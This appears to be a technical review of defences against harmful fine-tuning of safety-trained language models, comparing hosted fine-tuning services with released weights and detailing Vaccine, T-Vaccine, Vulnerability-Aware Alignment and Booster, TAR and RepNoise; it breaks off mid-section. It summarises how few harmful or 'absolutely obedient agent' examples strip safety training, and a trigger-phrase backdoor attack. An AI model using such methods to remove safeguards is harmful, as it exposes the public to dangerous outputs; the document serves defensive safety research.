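# Defences against harmful fine-tuning when the provider controls training and when the attacker holds the weights

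## Who controls training in hosted fine-tuning and with released weights

Harmful fine-tuning is further training that makes a safety-trained language model comply with harmful requests. It can be deliberate, as when someone trains a model on instructions for crimes, or accidental, as when a company customises a model on its own records and the model becomes less likely to refuse. Some providers sell fine-tuning as a service: a customer uploads data, and the provider trains a model on them and usually hosts the result. Other developers publish a model's weights, which anyone can download and train further. Researchers designed many of the best-known defences for fine-tuning services, where the provider controls training, so these defences may not work for published weights.

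### Safety training and fine-tuning

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Its behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that training adjusts. Developers first pre-train the model on a very large body of text, which gives it general ability but also a good deal of knowledge it shouldn't pass on. They then give it safety training, which research papers call alignment. In the simplest form, supervised fine-tuning, the developer assembles an alignment dataset of harmful prompts paired with safe answers, often refusals, and adjusts the weights until the model gives those answers a high probability. A more elaborate method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains the model using people's comparisons of alternative answers.

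Nothing in this machinery is peculiar to safety. A customer who wants a model that sorts complaints or writes in a house style supplies prompts with the desired answers, and the same kind of training follows. It minimises a loss,

L(θ) = − Σ log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ),

where θ stands for the weights, uᵢ for the i-th prompt and aᵢ for its answer. The loss is high when the model gives the desired answers a low probability. Each training step takes a small batch of examples, computes the gradient of the loss (the direction in which it rises fastest) and moves the weights a little the other way. In the plainest version the update is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ). The number η is the learning rate, and it sets how far the weights move in one step. One pass through the whole dataset is an epoch, so 1,000 examples in batches of five make an epoch of 200 steps. Learning rate, batch size and number of epochs are hyperparameters: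 whoever runs the training picks them beforehand.

Adjusting every weight of a large model takes a lot of computing resources. *LoRA* (2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, which reduces this requirement by keeping the original weights fixed and training small matrices added to each layer. Where the original layer multiplies its input by a matrix W, the adapted layer uses W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices that together hold far fewer numbers than W. On GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, the method cut the number of trainable parameters by a factor of up to 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three.

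### How little data it takes

In 2023 several research groups found that fine-tuning removes safety training with very little effort. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful prompts with harmful answers, for less than $0.20. They then tested the model on 330 other harmful instructions, with GPT-4 grading the answers. The share of answers given the worst grade rose from 1.8% before the training to 88.8% after it. On Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model that Meta had safety-trained, ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%, and fifty raised it to about 80%. The ten-example run on Llama took five gradient steps, which Qi and colleagues took as a sign that safety training changes a model only superficially.

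Fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when the data is not explicitly harmful. The same researchers wrote ten conversations in which the model adopts the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent" and carries out innocent requests. Ten epochs on these raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%. A single epoch on Alpaca, an ordinary instruction-following dataset, raised the rate from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also found that purely benign samples can compromise safety training. The effect depends on the samples, though. The survey *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) reports that training on sentiment labels alone barely changed a model's harmfulness, and that school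 mathematics problems did not raise it significantly either.

The survey also reports how loss changes during such a run. Loss falls on the harmful training examples and on harmful examples outside the training set, so the model learns a general tendency to give harmful answers as well as the specific answers it was trained on. Loss on the alignment dataset rises, so the safe answers that the provider trained into the model become less probable. Forgetting safe answers and relearning harmful ones can happen together, and different defences target one or the other.

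### Hosted fine-tuning

In hosted fine-tuning, the provider safety-trains a pre-trained model once, before any customer arrives. A customer then uploads a dataset, and the provider fine-tunes the safety-trained model on it. The provider may repair the model's safety before deploying it on its own servers, where the customer can send it prompts but never sees the weights. According to Huang and colleagues, the standard pipeline skips the repair. Repeating the full safety training for every request costs too much and can undo some of the customisation the customer paid for.

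Their survey sets out a threat model for this service, which defines what the attacker and defender can each do. Customers choose the data but not the training algorithm or the hyperparameters. A share p of their examples, called the harmful ratio, is harmful, and p may be zero. The provider controls everything else and can filter or alter the uploaded data, change the loss, set the learning rate and the number of steps, and examine the model before it goes live. Real services have been slightly less restrictive. When Qi and colleagues ran their attacks, OpenAI let customers set the number of epochs but no other hyperparameter.

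The threat model also assumes that the provider has the alignment dataset and a dataset of harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, so it can simulate an attack in advance. The examples in this simulation have to differ from the attacker's, since otherwise a test wouldn't show whether the defence works against attacks it wasn't trained on. Several papers also assume that the provider cannot cleanly separate harmful uploads from benign ones. This seems fair, since none of the moderation tools that Qi and colleagues tried, including their GPT-4 judge, flagged the obedient-agent conversations.

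A paying customer's reason for wanting a broken model on someone else's servers is less obvious. Huang and colleagues suggest that the customer usually doesn't want one and has only failed to clean the data. For the malicious case, they imagine a customer who poisons the model, draws harmful answers out of it and then holds the provider liable for them. Qi and colleagues assume more simply that the attacker wants a model without guardrails.

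### Full weight access

An attacker with full weight access can train, edit and run the model without the provider, whose control ends at release. The attacker chooses the data, learning rate, batch size, optimiser and number of steps, and whether to train all the weights or only LoRA matrices. If one run fails, the attacker can try again with other settings. The provider cannot filter the training data or inspect the model before it is used. The attacker can also skip training and edit the weights directly, or interfere with the model's internal representations while it runs. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026), which proposes a defence for both hosted fine-tuning and released weights, states that any realistic threat model must assume the attacker controls the hyperparameters and has a training budget.

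Huang and colleagues are pessimistic about defence in this setting, and they also doubt that it is the provider's problem. They argue that people who fine-tune and run their own copy of a model are responsible for what it produces, and that anyone could take a model that was broken from the start and claim it came from the developer's release. These arguments have some force on liability, but a fraud scheme written by such a model does the same harm whoever is legally responsible.

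Early work did not always separate hosted fine-tuning from released weights. The threat model of Qi and colleagues covers both, but it assumes the attacker uses the vendor's default training algorithm, so that the findings carry over to closed models. An attacker who holds the weights need not use that algorithm. Li and colleagues distinguish four kinds of access: inserting bad samples into training data, reading and modifying the weights, publishing doctored LoRA adapters for others to download, and uploading data to a black-box fine-tuning service.

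### Where a defender can act

The literature sorts defences by when they take effect.

- At the **alignment stage**, the developer changes the safety training itself so that refusals survive later fine-tuning, and any developer can do this, whether the model stays on its servers or goes out to the public.
- At the **fine-tuning stage**, whoever runs the training on the new data can filter those data, change the loss or limit how far the weights move, which means the provider in a hosted service and the attacker once the weights are out.
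- At the **post-fine-tuning stage**, whoever holds the finished model can repair it before deployment, and again that is the provider in a hosted service and the attacker otherwise.

The survey's current version adds a pre-training stage for work that removes harmful text from the training corpus.

Alignment-stage defences are appealing partly because a provider applies them only once, however many customers follow, whereas methods at the two later stages add computation to every fine-tuning request (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024, *Booster*). A developer who intends to publish weights has less choice, because alignment is the only one of the three stages that happens before release, and an attacker who wants a harmful model has no reason to constrain its training or repair it afterwards.

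### Resistance, stability and the two metrics

A defence aims for resistance and stability. Resistance means the model stays safe through fine-tuning. Stability means the model learns the customer's task about as well with the defence as without it. Papers report both because a provider could get perfect resistance by refusing to train at all.

The terms come from *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* (2024), where they are stricter. Strong resistance there requires

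f(M*[t], D_harmful) ≤ φ for every number of training steps t,

so that the harmfulness f of the defended model M* stays under a threshold φ however long the attacker trains. The survey by Huang and colleagues asks only for low harmfulness after "sufficient" steps on the customer's dataset, and in practice that means at the end of a run whose length the provider chose. The sense of stability has moved as well. In *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* it concerns how well the defended model does on a reference dataset, while the capacity to learn new harmless tasks is a separate condition, trainability, and an optional one. A company that sells fine-tuning can hardly treat it as optional, so the survey's definition of stability is really about trainability.

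The harmful score measures resistance. It is the percentage of answers to unseen harmful prompts that a classifier flags as unsafe, so lower is better. Fine-tune accuracy measures stability. It is the model's accuracy on the customer's own task after fine-tuning, so higher is better. Many papers take their classifier from BeaverTails, a public collection of harmful questions with both safe and unsafe answers. When Huang and colleagues tested this classifier as a filter, it passed 7.71% of harmful data as harmless and flagged 3.64% of harmless data, so a gap of two or three points between two defences deserves little weight. Other groups use different metrics with similar names. The percentages from Qi and colleagues above count only answers that GPT-4 graded 5 on a scale of 1 to 5, and they cannot be converted into harmful scores.

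### The common test bed

Much of the work on hosted fine-tuning reuses, with variations, an experiment from *Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024). The base model is Llama2-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model from 2023, in the version that Meta had not safety-trained. The researchers do the safety training themselves, on harmful prompts and safe answers from BeaverTails. Their simulated customer wants a sentiment classifier and uploads 1,000 examples with p = 0.1, so 900 come from SST2, a set of film-review sentences labelled positive or negative, and 100 are harmful examples from BeaverTails. The provider fine-tunes with LoRA for 20 epochs at a learning rate of 1e-5, which takes 4,000 steps in batches of five. The researchers then measure the harmful score on 500 unseen harmful prompts and the fine-tune accuracy on 500 SST2 test sentences.

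The low learning rate is deliberate. Huang and colleagues explain in the survey that it is enough to learn SST2 and does not raise the harmful score much. Only a party that controls training can count on such a setting.

Researchers also have reasons to start from an unaligned model. An alignment-stage defence changes the safety training, so it needs a model that has not yet had that training. And nobody outside Meta knows exactly what went into a finished model such as Llama-2-7b-Chat, so a defence might succeed only because of some undisclosed step. The drawback is that safety training in a university laboratory can be weak. The table gives harmful scores after the customer's fine-tuning for models with ordinary supervised safety training and no special defence. The scores come from *Vaccine*, *Booster* and *Lisa* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024). In *Lisa*, the customer uploads 5,000 examples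 by default.

| Experiment | Customer's examples | No harmful data | p = 0.1 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Vaccine*, Huang and colleagues | 1,000 | 48.6 | 55.2 | 60.0 |
| *Lisa*, Huang and colleagues | 5,000 | 34.6 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| *Booster*, Huang and colleagues | 1,000 | 1.3 | 33.7 | 61.7 |

In *Vaccine* and *Lisa*, between a third and a half of the answers are unsafe even when the customer's data are clean. The attack therefore adds comparatively little, and a defence can look mediocre or impressive for reasons unrelated to the attack. *Vaccine* also reports a result it calls counter-intuitive. After clean fine-tuning, a model with no safety training scored 34.2, better than the safety-trained model's 48.6. The safety-trained model did better only when the data included harmful examples, scoring 55.2 against 77.6 at p = 0.1.

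The harmful score in *Booster* starts almost at zero. The size of the alignment dataset probably accounts for much of the difference, since *Booster* used 5,000 alignment examples and the survey gives 1,000 for the earlier set-up. With only 500 examples, the harmful score of a model with the Vaccine defence rose from 28.3 to 60.2 under the same attack. Absolute scores from different papers are therefore poor evidence about which defence is better, and comparisons within one paper are much safer. The base model also affects the score. At p = 0.1, ordinary safety training gave final harmful scores of 33.7 on Llama2-7B, 25.5 on Alibaba's Qwen2-7B and 64.3 on Google's Gemma2-9B.

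Harmful training data hardly changes accuracy on the fine-tuning task. *Vaccine* reports 94.2% accuracy with clean data and 94.4% with 10% harmful data (p = 0.1), so a provider who checked only whether the sentiment classifier worked would see nothing wrong.

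## Vaccine and other alignment methods that perturb hidden embeddings

Vaccine changes only the alignment stage, so the customer's fine-tuning runs as usual. While safety-training the model, the provider disturbs its internal activations so that the safe answers are more likely to survive the disturbance that a customer's data will cause later. The method needs only the alignment dataset, with no harmful answers or knowledge of the customer's data. Later defences also train under a worst-case disturbance, but change which layers the provider disturbs or which training examples it concentrates on.

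### Embedding drift

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which outputs vectors that the next layer takes as input. Researchers call these vectors hidden embeddings. Huang and colleagues wanted to know what happens to them when fine-tuning breaks a model's safety training. They safety-trained Llama2-7B, fine-tuned it on SST2 with different harmful ratios, and ran the same alignment data through the model before and after. Embedding drift is the distance between the two sets of outputs,

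drift = ‖e_after − e_before‖,

where e is the output of the attention layers (the parts of the model that combine information from different tokens) and ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. Drift grew with p, and so did the loss on the alignment data and the harmful score.

Some drift is unavoidable. If a layer multiplies its input x by a matrix W, and fine-tuning changes W to W + ΔW, the output moves by ΔW·x. This also happens in harmless fine-tuning, so the existence of drift explains little by itself. Two findings suggest that drift matters. Drift and harmfulness rise together as p rises, and in the undefended model drift began to climb at around step 1,000, before the alignment loss began to climb at around step 1,500.

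*Vaccine* is inconsistent about whether embedding drift causes the broken alignment. It calls drift "a probable cause" in the abstract, the link a conjecture in the analysis, and drift "the cause" in the list of contributions. "Conjecture" seems right, because harmful data change the weights, and the changed weights could produce both the drift and the harmful answers without either producing the other. In *Booster*, Huang and colleagues later named the perturbation of the weights themselves as a probable cause.

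A better test is to hold drift fixed and see whether safety still fails. In *Safety Anchor*, Lu, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained Llama3.1-8B on harmful examples while penalising any drift in its internal representations from those of the safety-trained model. Between steps 120 and 480, the drift stayed near 35 but the harmful score rose from 12 to 59. Ordinary training on harmless SST2 data caused more drift than that. So the size of the drift is not enough to tell whether a model is safe.

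The experiment does not rule out a narrower version of the hypothesis, in which the direction of embedding drift matters more than its distance. Lu and colleagues do not state which inputs they used to measure drift, and the direction can change even if the distance stays at 35. *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) reports that when fine-tuning changes a model's behaviour, its representations also shift along particular internal directions associated with alignment. That evidence is also correlational, but it suggests that the narrower version may be right.

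### The min-max objective

Vaccine trains the model to keep giving safe answers when something pushes its embeddings off course. Write ε_l for a perturbation added to the output of layer l, so that

e_l = f_l(e_{l−1}) + ε_l,

where f_l is the layer's normal computation. The provider then solves

min over θ, max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ, of (1/N) Σ ℓ(θ, ε; uᵢ, aᵢ).

Here θ, uᵢ and aᵢ are the weights, prompts and answers as before, N is the number of alignment examples, and ε is the set of perturbations across all L layers. The inner maximisation finds the perturbation, with total size at most ρ, that makes the safe answers least likely. The outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the safe answers stay likely under that perturbation. Even a perfect solution would cover only perturbations up to size ρ, and an attacker who can train for as long as they like is not bound by that limit.

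Finding the exact worst disturbance at every step would cost too much, so Huang and colleagues approximate the loss by a straight line:

ℓ(θ, ε) ≈ ℓ(θ, 0) + Σ ε_l · g_l,

where g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at layer l. A sum like this is largest when the perturbation points along the gradient and uses the whole budget, which gives

ε_l = ρ · g_l / √(‖g₁‖² + … + ‖g_L‖²).

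The denominator contains the gradients of every layer because the limit ρ covers all the layers jointly. Take a model with two layers whose embeddings are single numbers, with gradients 3 and 4, and let ρ = 2. The joint norm of the gradients is √(9 + 16) = 5. The perturbations are 2 × 3/5 = 1.2 and 2 × 4/5 = 1.6, so the layer with the larger gradient is perturbed more. Their joint norm is √(1.44 + 2.56) = 2, which is equal to ρ. Under the approximation, the loss will rise by 1.2 × 3 + 1.6 × 4 = 10.

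This detail matters when comparing values of ρ across papers. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (Akram, Yenugu and colleagues, 2026) combines Vaccine with Booster and normalises each layer separately, so every layer gets a perturbation of size ρ. In the example, both perturbations would have size 2. Across the 32 layers of Llama2-7B, a ρ of 2 under this rule allows a joint perturbation of about 11.3, compared with 2 under Vaccine's rule.

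Vaccine's objective rewards a model for tolerating displaced embeddings. It does not directly penalise drift, so it does not guarantee that the embeddings will move less during fine-tuning, but Huang and colleagues measured less drift in models trained with Vaccine.

### How a training step works

Each step of Vaccine's safety training runs the same batch of alignment examples through the model twice.

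1. A first forward and backward pass computes the gradient of the loss with respect to each layer's embedding. The weights do not change yet.
2. The formula above turns these gradients into a perturbation for each layer.
3. A second forward pass adds the perturbations to the layers' outputs, and a second backward pass computes the gradient of the disturbed loss with respect to the weights.
4. The optimiser updates the weights with that second gradient, and the next step starts with a new batch.

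The finished model runs without any perturbation. On Llama2-7B, a training step took 0.73 seconds, compared with 0.37 for ordinary safety training, and used about 0.1 GB more memory.

Vaccine's implementation uses LoRA, and its results depend on how the adapters are arranged. By default, Huang and colleagues train one adapter for safety, merge it into the model, and train a new one on the customer's data. When they used a single adapter for both stages, Vaccine's harmful score on SST2 rose from 48.9 to 55.2. Ordinary safety training with two adapters scored 55.7, so using a single adapter removed nearly all of Vaccine's advantage over it.

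The Vaccine paper also tests computing the perturbation only once every 100 steps, which removed nearly all of the extra time and raised the harmful score only from 50.4 to 51.0. Even an interval of 10,000 steps gave 53.2, against 59.2 with no defence. This last result is odd because safety training lasts about 20,000 steps at the paper's usual settings, and the published pseudocode adds a perturbation only on the steps that compute one, so only about two steps would be perturbed. Perhaps the actual code keeps adding the old perturbation in between. If so, a perturbation computed thousands of steps earlier on different examples works nearly as well as a fresh one, which makes it less clear that Vaccine succeeds by anticipating the worst perturbation.

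### What Vaccine achieves

The main experiment uses the common test bed and varies the harmful ratio.

| Harmful ratio | Harmful score, ordinary alignment | Harmful score, Vaccine | Fine-tune accuracy, ordinary alignment | Fine-tune accuracy, Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.6 | 42.4 | 94.2 | 92.6 |
| 0.01 | 49.8 | 42.2 | 94.4 | 92.6 |
| 0.05 | 52.6 | 42.8 | 94.8 | 93.0 |
| 0.1 | 55.2 | 48.2 | 94.4 | 93.8 |
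| 0.2 | 60.0 | 56.6 | 94.2 | 95.0 |
| Average | 53.2 | 46.4 | 94.4 | 93.4 |

Vaccine lowers the harmful score at every ratio of harmful data, by 9.8 points at best, and lowers accuracy by one point on average. The benefit shrinks as the share of harmful data grows, and at p = 0.2 it is 3.4 points. That difference could be chance, because a score near 50 from 500 prompts has a standard error of about 2.2 points from the choice of prompts alone. The paper gives no error bars. On the shrinking benefit, Huang and colleagues argue that providers can spot heavily poisoned uploads more easily, which is plausible for a company that screens its customers' data.

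With Vaccine, nearly half the answers to harmful prompts are still unsafe at p = 0.1, and more than half at p = 0.2. These rates are too high for a provider to release the model to the public as aligned. Even before fine-tuning on any customer data, 43.8% of the Vaccine-trained model's answers were unsafe, so the attack at p = 0.1 added only about four percentage points.

The harmful score can also be misleading at this level. When asked how to play Russian roulette, the Vaccine model told the user to download the game from the Russian developer's website, and the classifier marked the answer harmless. A similar effect explains why a model with no safety training could look safer than a safety-trained one after clean fine-tuning on SST2. Fine-tuning on SST2 trains the model to give one-word answers. When asked how to make counterfeit money, the unaligned model replied "counterfeit", which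 the classifier also marked harmless.

Vaccine also beat ordinary alignment on two other base models, OPT-2.7B and Vicuna-7B, and on three other customer tasks. It lowered the score from 52.6 to 41.6 on AGNEWS, which asks for the topic of a news story, and from 67.8 to 54.0 on AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions. The gain was smallest on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems on which the customer's run is much longer, where the score fell only from 68.4 to 65.0. With p fixed at 0.05, increasing the upload from 500 examples to 2,500 raised Vaccine's score from 41.4 to 55.4. Since the number of epochs stayed the same, the larger upload also meant five times as many training steps.

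The harmful data in all of these tests comes from BeaverTails, which is also the source of the alignment prompts. Li and colleagues note that nobody has systematically tested defences of this kind against harmful data from other sources. Huang and colleagues also did not try Vaccine with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they say would have needed more computing resources than they had.

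### The size of the perturbation

The provider has to choose ρ, and a larger value improves safety but lowers accuracy. These results are for p = 0.1. The last column is the loss on the alignment data after the customer's fine-tuning.

| ρ | Harmful score | Fine-tune accuracy | Final alignment loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0437 |
| 0.1 | 56.8 | 95.0 | 0.0300 |
| 1 | 54.4 | 94.4 | 0.0075 |
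| 2 | 49.0 | 93.6 | 0.0065 |
| 5 | 46.2 | 92.8 | 0.0071 |
| 10 | 44.2 | 89.0 | 0.0089 |

Raising ρ from 2 to 10 lowers the harmful score by about five points and accuracy by about the same amount. The last column fits poorly with the theory behind the method. Raising ρ from 0.01 to 1 cut the final alignment loss by more than four fifths, so the model retained its safe answers far better, yet the harmful score was 54.4 in both cases. Evidently, a model can retain its safe answers to the alignment prompts and still answer new prompts harmfully.

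Random noise is a useful control because Vaccine might work simply by disrupting training. Huang and colleagues replaced the computed perturbation with Gaussian noise of various strengths. Noise with a variance of 0.01 gave a harmful score of 53.6 and an accuracy of 69.6, both worse than Vaccine at ρ = 2. Stronger noise lowered the harmful score to 16.6, but accuracy fell to 46.6, below chance for a two-way choice. The direction of the perturbation therefore contributes to Vaccine's effect, at least when the provider also wants a usable classifier.

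A value of ρ that works well in one set-up may work poorly in another. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports a search over values from 0.1 to 200 for a comparison with Vaccine. The best was 20, ten times the value that later papers usually copy from Huang and colleagues. Li and colleagues warn that a bad choice can make the defence fail or the training unstable. Akram and colleagues varied ρ in their combined method and found the least flagged content at the largest value they tried. But they tested on ten prompts with one run per setting, and two runs of an identical configuration kept 20% and 40% of refusals, so their results are weak evidence about the effect of ρ.

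### Vaccine in other groups' experiments

Researchers usually compare a new defence with older ones. *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) and *Vulnerability-Aware Alignment* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested Vaccine on Llama2-7B, and Lu and colleagues tested it on Llama3.1-8B. The table shows harmful scores for SST2 at p = 0.1.

| Experiment | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | Reduction |
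|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | 55.2 | 48.2 | 7.0 |
| Liu and colleagues | 30.9 | 23.8 | 7.2 |
| Chen and colleagues | 32.9 | 27.7 | 5.2 |
| Lu and colleagues | 67.8 | 61.4 | 6.4 |

The starting points differ enormously, but the reduction is between five and seven points every time. Vaccine's lead author also worked on *Targeted Vaccine*, but the other two teams share no authors with the original paper and had every reason to want a weak baseline. A small benefit at p = 0.1 is about as well established as anything in this literature. At p = 0.2 the agreement ends, with reductions of 3.4, 26.2, 2.2 and 10.0 points in the same order. (The scores that Lu and colleagues print for Vaccine on another model, Qwen2.5-7B, repeat three of their Llama scores to the decimal, which looks like a copying mistake.)

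Lu and colleagues also simulated a customer who ties the harmful answers to a trigger phrase, so the model behaves well until the phrase appears in a prompt. Vaccine gave no protection against this attack, scoring 67.2 with the phrase present, compared with 65.7 for ordinary fine-tuning.

### T-Vaccine

Vaccine perturbs every layer at every step, so it has to keep the gradients and activations of every layer in memory. Liu and colleagues varied how many layers of Llama2-7B they perturbed, counting from the first. The harmful score was 14.6 with about 20 layers and 23.75 with all 32, so perturbing the final layers made the defence worse. They then measured how strongly each layer's embeddings affect the loss on harmful examples, and found small gradients in the last ten layers.

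Targeted Vaccine, or T-Vaccine, turns this into a sampling rule. Unlike Vaccine, it needs a harmful dataset, though 200 examples are enough. Every 200 steps, the provider runs a batch of these examples through the model and computes a score s_l for each layer, the norm of the harmful loss's gradient with respect to that layer's embedding. Layer l gets the sampling probability s_l / Σ s_k. At each training step, the provider draws eight layers with these probabilities, freezes the others, and carries out Vaccine's two passes on the eight. The limit ρ applies jointly to the sampled layers.

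Freezing most of the model saves memory because frozen layers need no stored gradients or activations. Peak memory use was 23.45 GB, compared with 34.25 GB for Vaccine and 33.76 GB for ordinary safety training, so the training fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card.

| Harmful ratio | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 14.4 | 9.2 | 4.4 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 23.8 | 15.0 |
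| 0.2 | 71.9 | 45.7 | 30.3 |
| 0.4 | 79.2 | 59.9 | 48.3 |

These harmful scores start near zero because Liu and colleagues used a different, enriched version of the BeaverTails alignment data. Within the experiment, the improvement is large. T-Vaccine's average accuracy on SST2 was 92.0, about the same as Vaccine's 91.6 and below the 94.4 of ordinary alignment. T-Vaccine also did better on the other customer tasks, with a harmful score of 18.0 on GSM8K against 34.3 for Vaccine. On Qwen2-7B, ordinary alignment already had a harmful score of 2.6, which left little room for improvement, and T-Vaccine scored 2.4.

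The reason T-Vaccine works better is harder to identify because it differs from Vaccine in three ways. It trains fewer layers, uses harmful data to choose them, and concentrates the perturbation in them. Liu and colleagues ran Vaccine at ρ = 2 and T-Vaccine at ρ = 3. If gradients were equal across layers, each of Vaccine's 32 layers would get a perturbation of about 0.35, and each of T-Vaccine's eight would get about 1.06. The sampling rule may not add much safety, since perturbing a fixed block of about 20 early layers had already given 14.6. Its clearest benefit is lower memory use.

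The tuning experiments also suggest that the harmful score is quite noisy. As ρ went from 1 to 6 in steps of one, the score was 14.8, 16.2, 15.0, 19.8, 10.6 and 16.6. All six scores were below Vaccine's 23.75, but the nine-point drop between ρ = 4 and ρ = 5 is as large as T-Vaccine's advantage over Vaccine at p = 0.1. The provider set the learning rate and the number of epochs in every run, so these experiments don't show how well T-Vaccine works against an attacker who chooses both.

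### Vulnerability-Aware Alignment

Chen and colleagues looked at the training examples instead of the layers. Their method also prepares the model for a worst-case disturbance, but it perturbs the weights rather than the hidden embeddings. They add the observation that fine-tuning erases safety training unevenly.

To find out which safe answers a model loses, they fine-tuned a safety-trained model and checked its answers to the alignment prompts again and again along the way. For each example i they counted

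Fᵢ = the number of checks at which the answer is harmful, although it was safe before fine-tuning.

An example is vulnerable if Fᵢ is above zero. Mixing 10% or 20% harmful data into the fine-tuning set roughly doubled the share of forgotten examples compared with clean data, but many of the same examples were forgotten at every ratio. The forgotten examples also overlapped heavily across SST2, AGNEWS and GSM8K. This overlap makes the method practical, because a provider who cannot see a future customer's data can do a trial fine-tuning run on other data. Chen and colleagues use Alpaca with 10% harmful data mixed in for this run, and sort the alignment dataset into vulnerable and invulnerable groups.

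Ordinary training minimises the average loss. The invulnerable group is much larger, so it dominates the average and the model learns the vulnerable examples less securely. The new objective targets whichever group is doing worse:

min over θ, max over groups i, of fᵢ(θ), with fᵢ(θ) = (1 − λ)·ℓᵢ(θ) + λ·ℓᵢ(θ + εᵢ).

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on group i, and εᵢ is a small change to the weights in the direction that raises this loss fastest. The factor λ grows from 0 to 1 during training, so the model first learns the safe answers and then learns to keep them when its weights shift.

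A sampler decides which group to train on. It starts with equal probabilities q, draws a group, and computes a reward rᵢ = fᵢ/qᵢ, where fᵢ is the group's loss. Dividing by qᵢ corrects for some groups being drawn less often than others. The sampler then multiplies qᵢ by exp(η·rᵢ), where η is a step size, and rescales the probabilities so that they sum to 1. Suppose both groups start at 0.5, the sampler draws the vulnerable group, its loss is 1, and η = 0.1. The reward is 2, so 0.5 becomes 0.5 × e^0.2 ≈ 0.61, and after rescaling the vulnerable group has a probability of 0.55. A group with a high loss gains probability faster, and this advantage shrinks as its loss falls.

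Chen and colleagues trained all the weights of Llama2-7B in both stages, without LoRA, at p = 0.1. Averaged over SST2, AGNEWS, GSM8K and AlpacaEval, their method had a harmful score of 24.8, against 31.3 for Vaccine and 34.5 for ordinary alignment. Average accuracy was 56.8, against 55.0 and 56.2. On SST2, the method's harmful score was 20.0. Removing the grouping raised the score to 26.4, about halfway to the 32.9 of ordinary alignment, so the grouping seems to contribute about as much as the rest of the method. Training only on the vulnerable group gave 29.3, which means the model still needs the easy examples. Moving 10% of the examples into the wrong group raised the score only to 21.1.

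The groups also transferred to another model. Chen and colleagues reused the groups from Llama2-7B to train Qwen2.5-7B, which scored 22.1 after five epochs of harmful fine-tuning, against 29.5 for Vaccine and 33.1 for ordinary alignment. A provider with several models might therefore need only one rehearsal. The safety training takes about 1.5 times as much computation as ordinary alignment, compared with twice as much for Vaccine, because the early steps mostly skip the perturbation. The 1.5 figure appears to exclude the rehearsal.

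More harmful data still weakened the defence. On SST2, the harmful score rose from 12.4 with clean data to 25.3 at p = 0.2, and Chen and colleagues describe this sensitivity as a common weakness of alignment-stage methods. Longer fine-tuning by the customer also weakened the defence. At p = 0.1, the score was 14.6 after one epoch and 20.0 after five, the longest run they tried.

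## Alignment against simulated harmful fine-tuning

Vaccine trains only on safe answers, so the provider learns nothing during safety training about how the model will react to harmful data. In several other alignment-stage defences, the developer imitates an attacker's training on harmful prompts paired with harmful answers, and adjusts the weights so that the attack achieves less. RepNoise and TAR are designed to keep harmful answers improbable, and Booster is designed to slow down the learning of them. CTRAP, SEAM and SDD let the attack go ahead but make it ruin the model.

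### Three penalties on the harmful loss

Write f(θ) for the loss on the alignment dataset and h(θ) for the loss on the harmful dataset. A low f means that the model gives safe answers a high probability, and a low h means the same for harmful answers. Ordinary safety training minimises f. An attacker who fine-tunes on harmful data minimises h, and the developer can rehearse one step of that attack by computing

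θ′ = θ − α · ∇h(θ)/‖∇h(θ)‖.

The gradient ∇h gives the direction, and dividing it by its own length means that the weights always move a distance α.

Each method adds its own term to f. *Representation Noising* (Rosati, Wehner and colleagues, 2024) proposed RepNoise for released weights. RepNoise raises h(θ) before any attack and scrambles the model's hidden embeddings of harmful text. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR (tampering attack resistance), which keeps h high after the simulated attack. Booster, from Huang and colleagues, penalises the drop from h(θ) to h(θ′).

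Suppose the simulated step lowers h from 2.0 to 1.4 in model A, and from 1.5 to 1.4 in model B. The table gives the term each method would minimise, where λ is its weight. TAR appears in a one-step form that Huang and colleagues wrote to compare it with Booster.

| Method | Term to minimise | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepNoise, without its noise term | −λ log h(θ) | −0.69λ | −0.41λ |
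| TAR, with one simulated step | −λ h(θ′) | −1.4λ | −1.4λ |
| Booster | λ(h(θ) − h(θ′)) | 0.6λ | 0.1λ |

A scores better on the raw harmful loss because harmful answers start out less probable in A. Both models score the same on TAR's term because the simulated fine-tuning leaves them in the same state. B scores much better on Booster's term, even though harmful answers start out more probable in B.

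Which preference is right depends on what happens after the first step. If h kept falling in each model at its first-step rate, a second step would leave A at 0.8 and B at 1.3, making B the better choice. TAR would also favour B if it simulated two steps. Booster simulates only one, so it relies on the assumption that if h falls slowly at first, it will keep falling slowly. Its penalty is also zero for a model that already gives harmful answers because its h is stuck at a very low value, so only f rules out such a model.

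### RepNoise

Safety training seems to leave most of a model's harmful knowledge in place and to build a route around it. Li and colleagues describe evidence that fine-tuning often adds only a thin "wrapper" to existing abilities, which further training can strip off. Rosati and colleagues therefore try to remove the information that an attacker would recover. Their loss has three parts:

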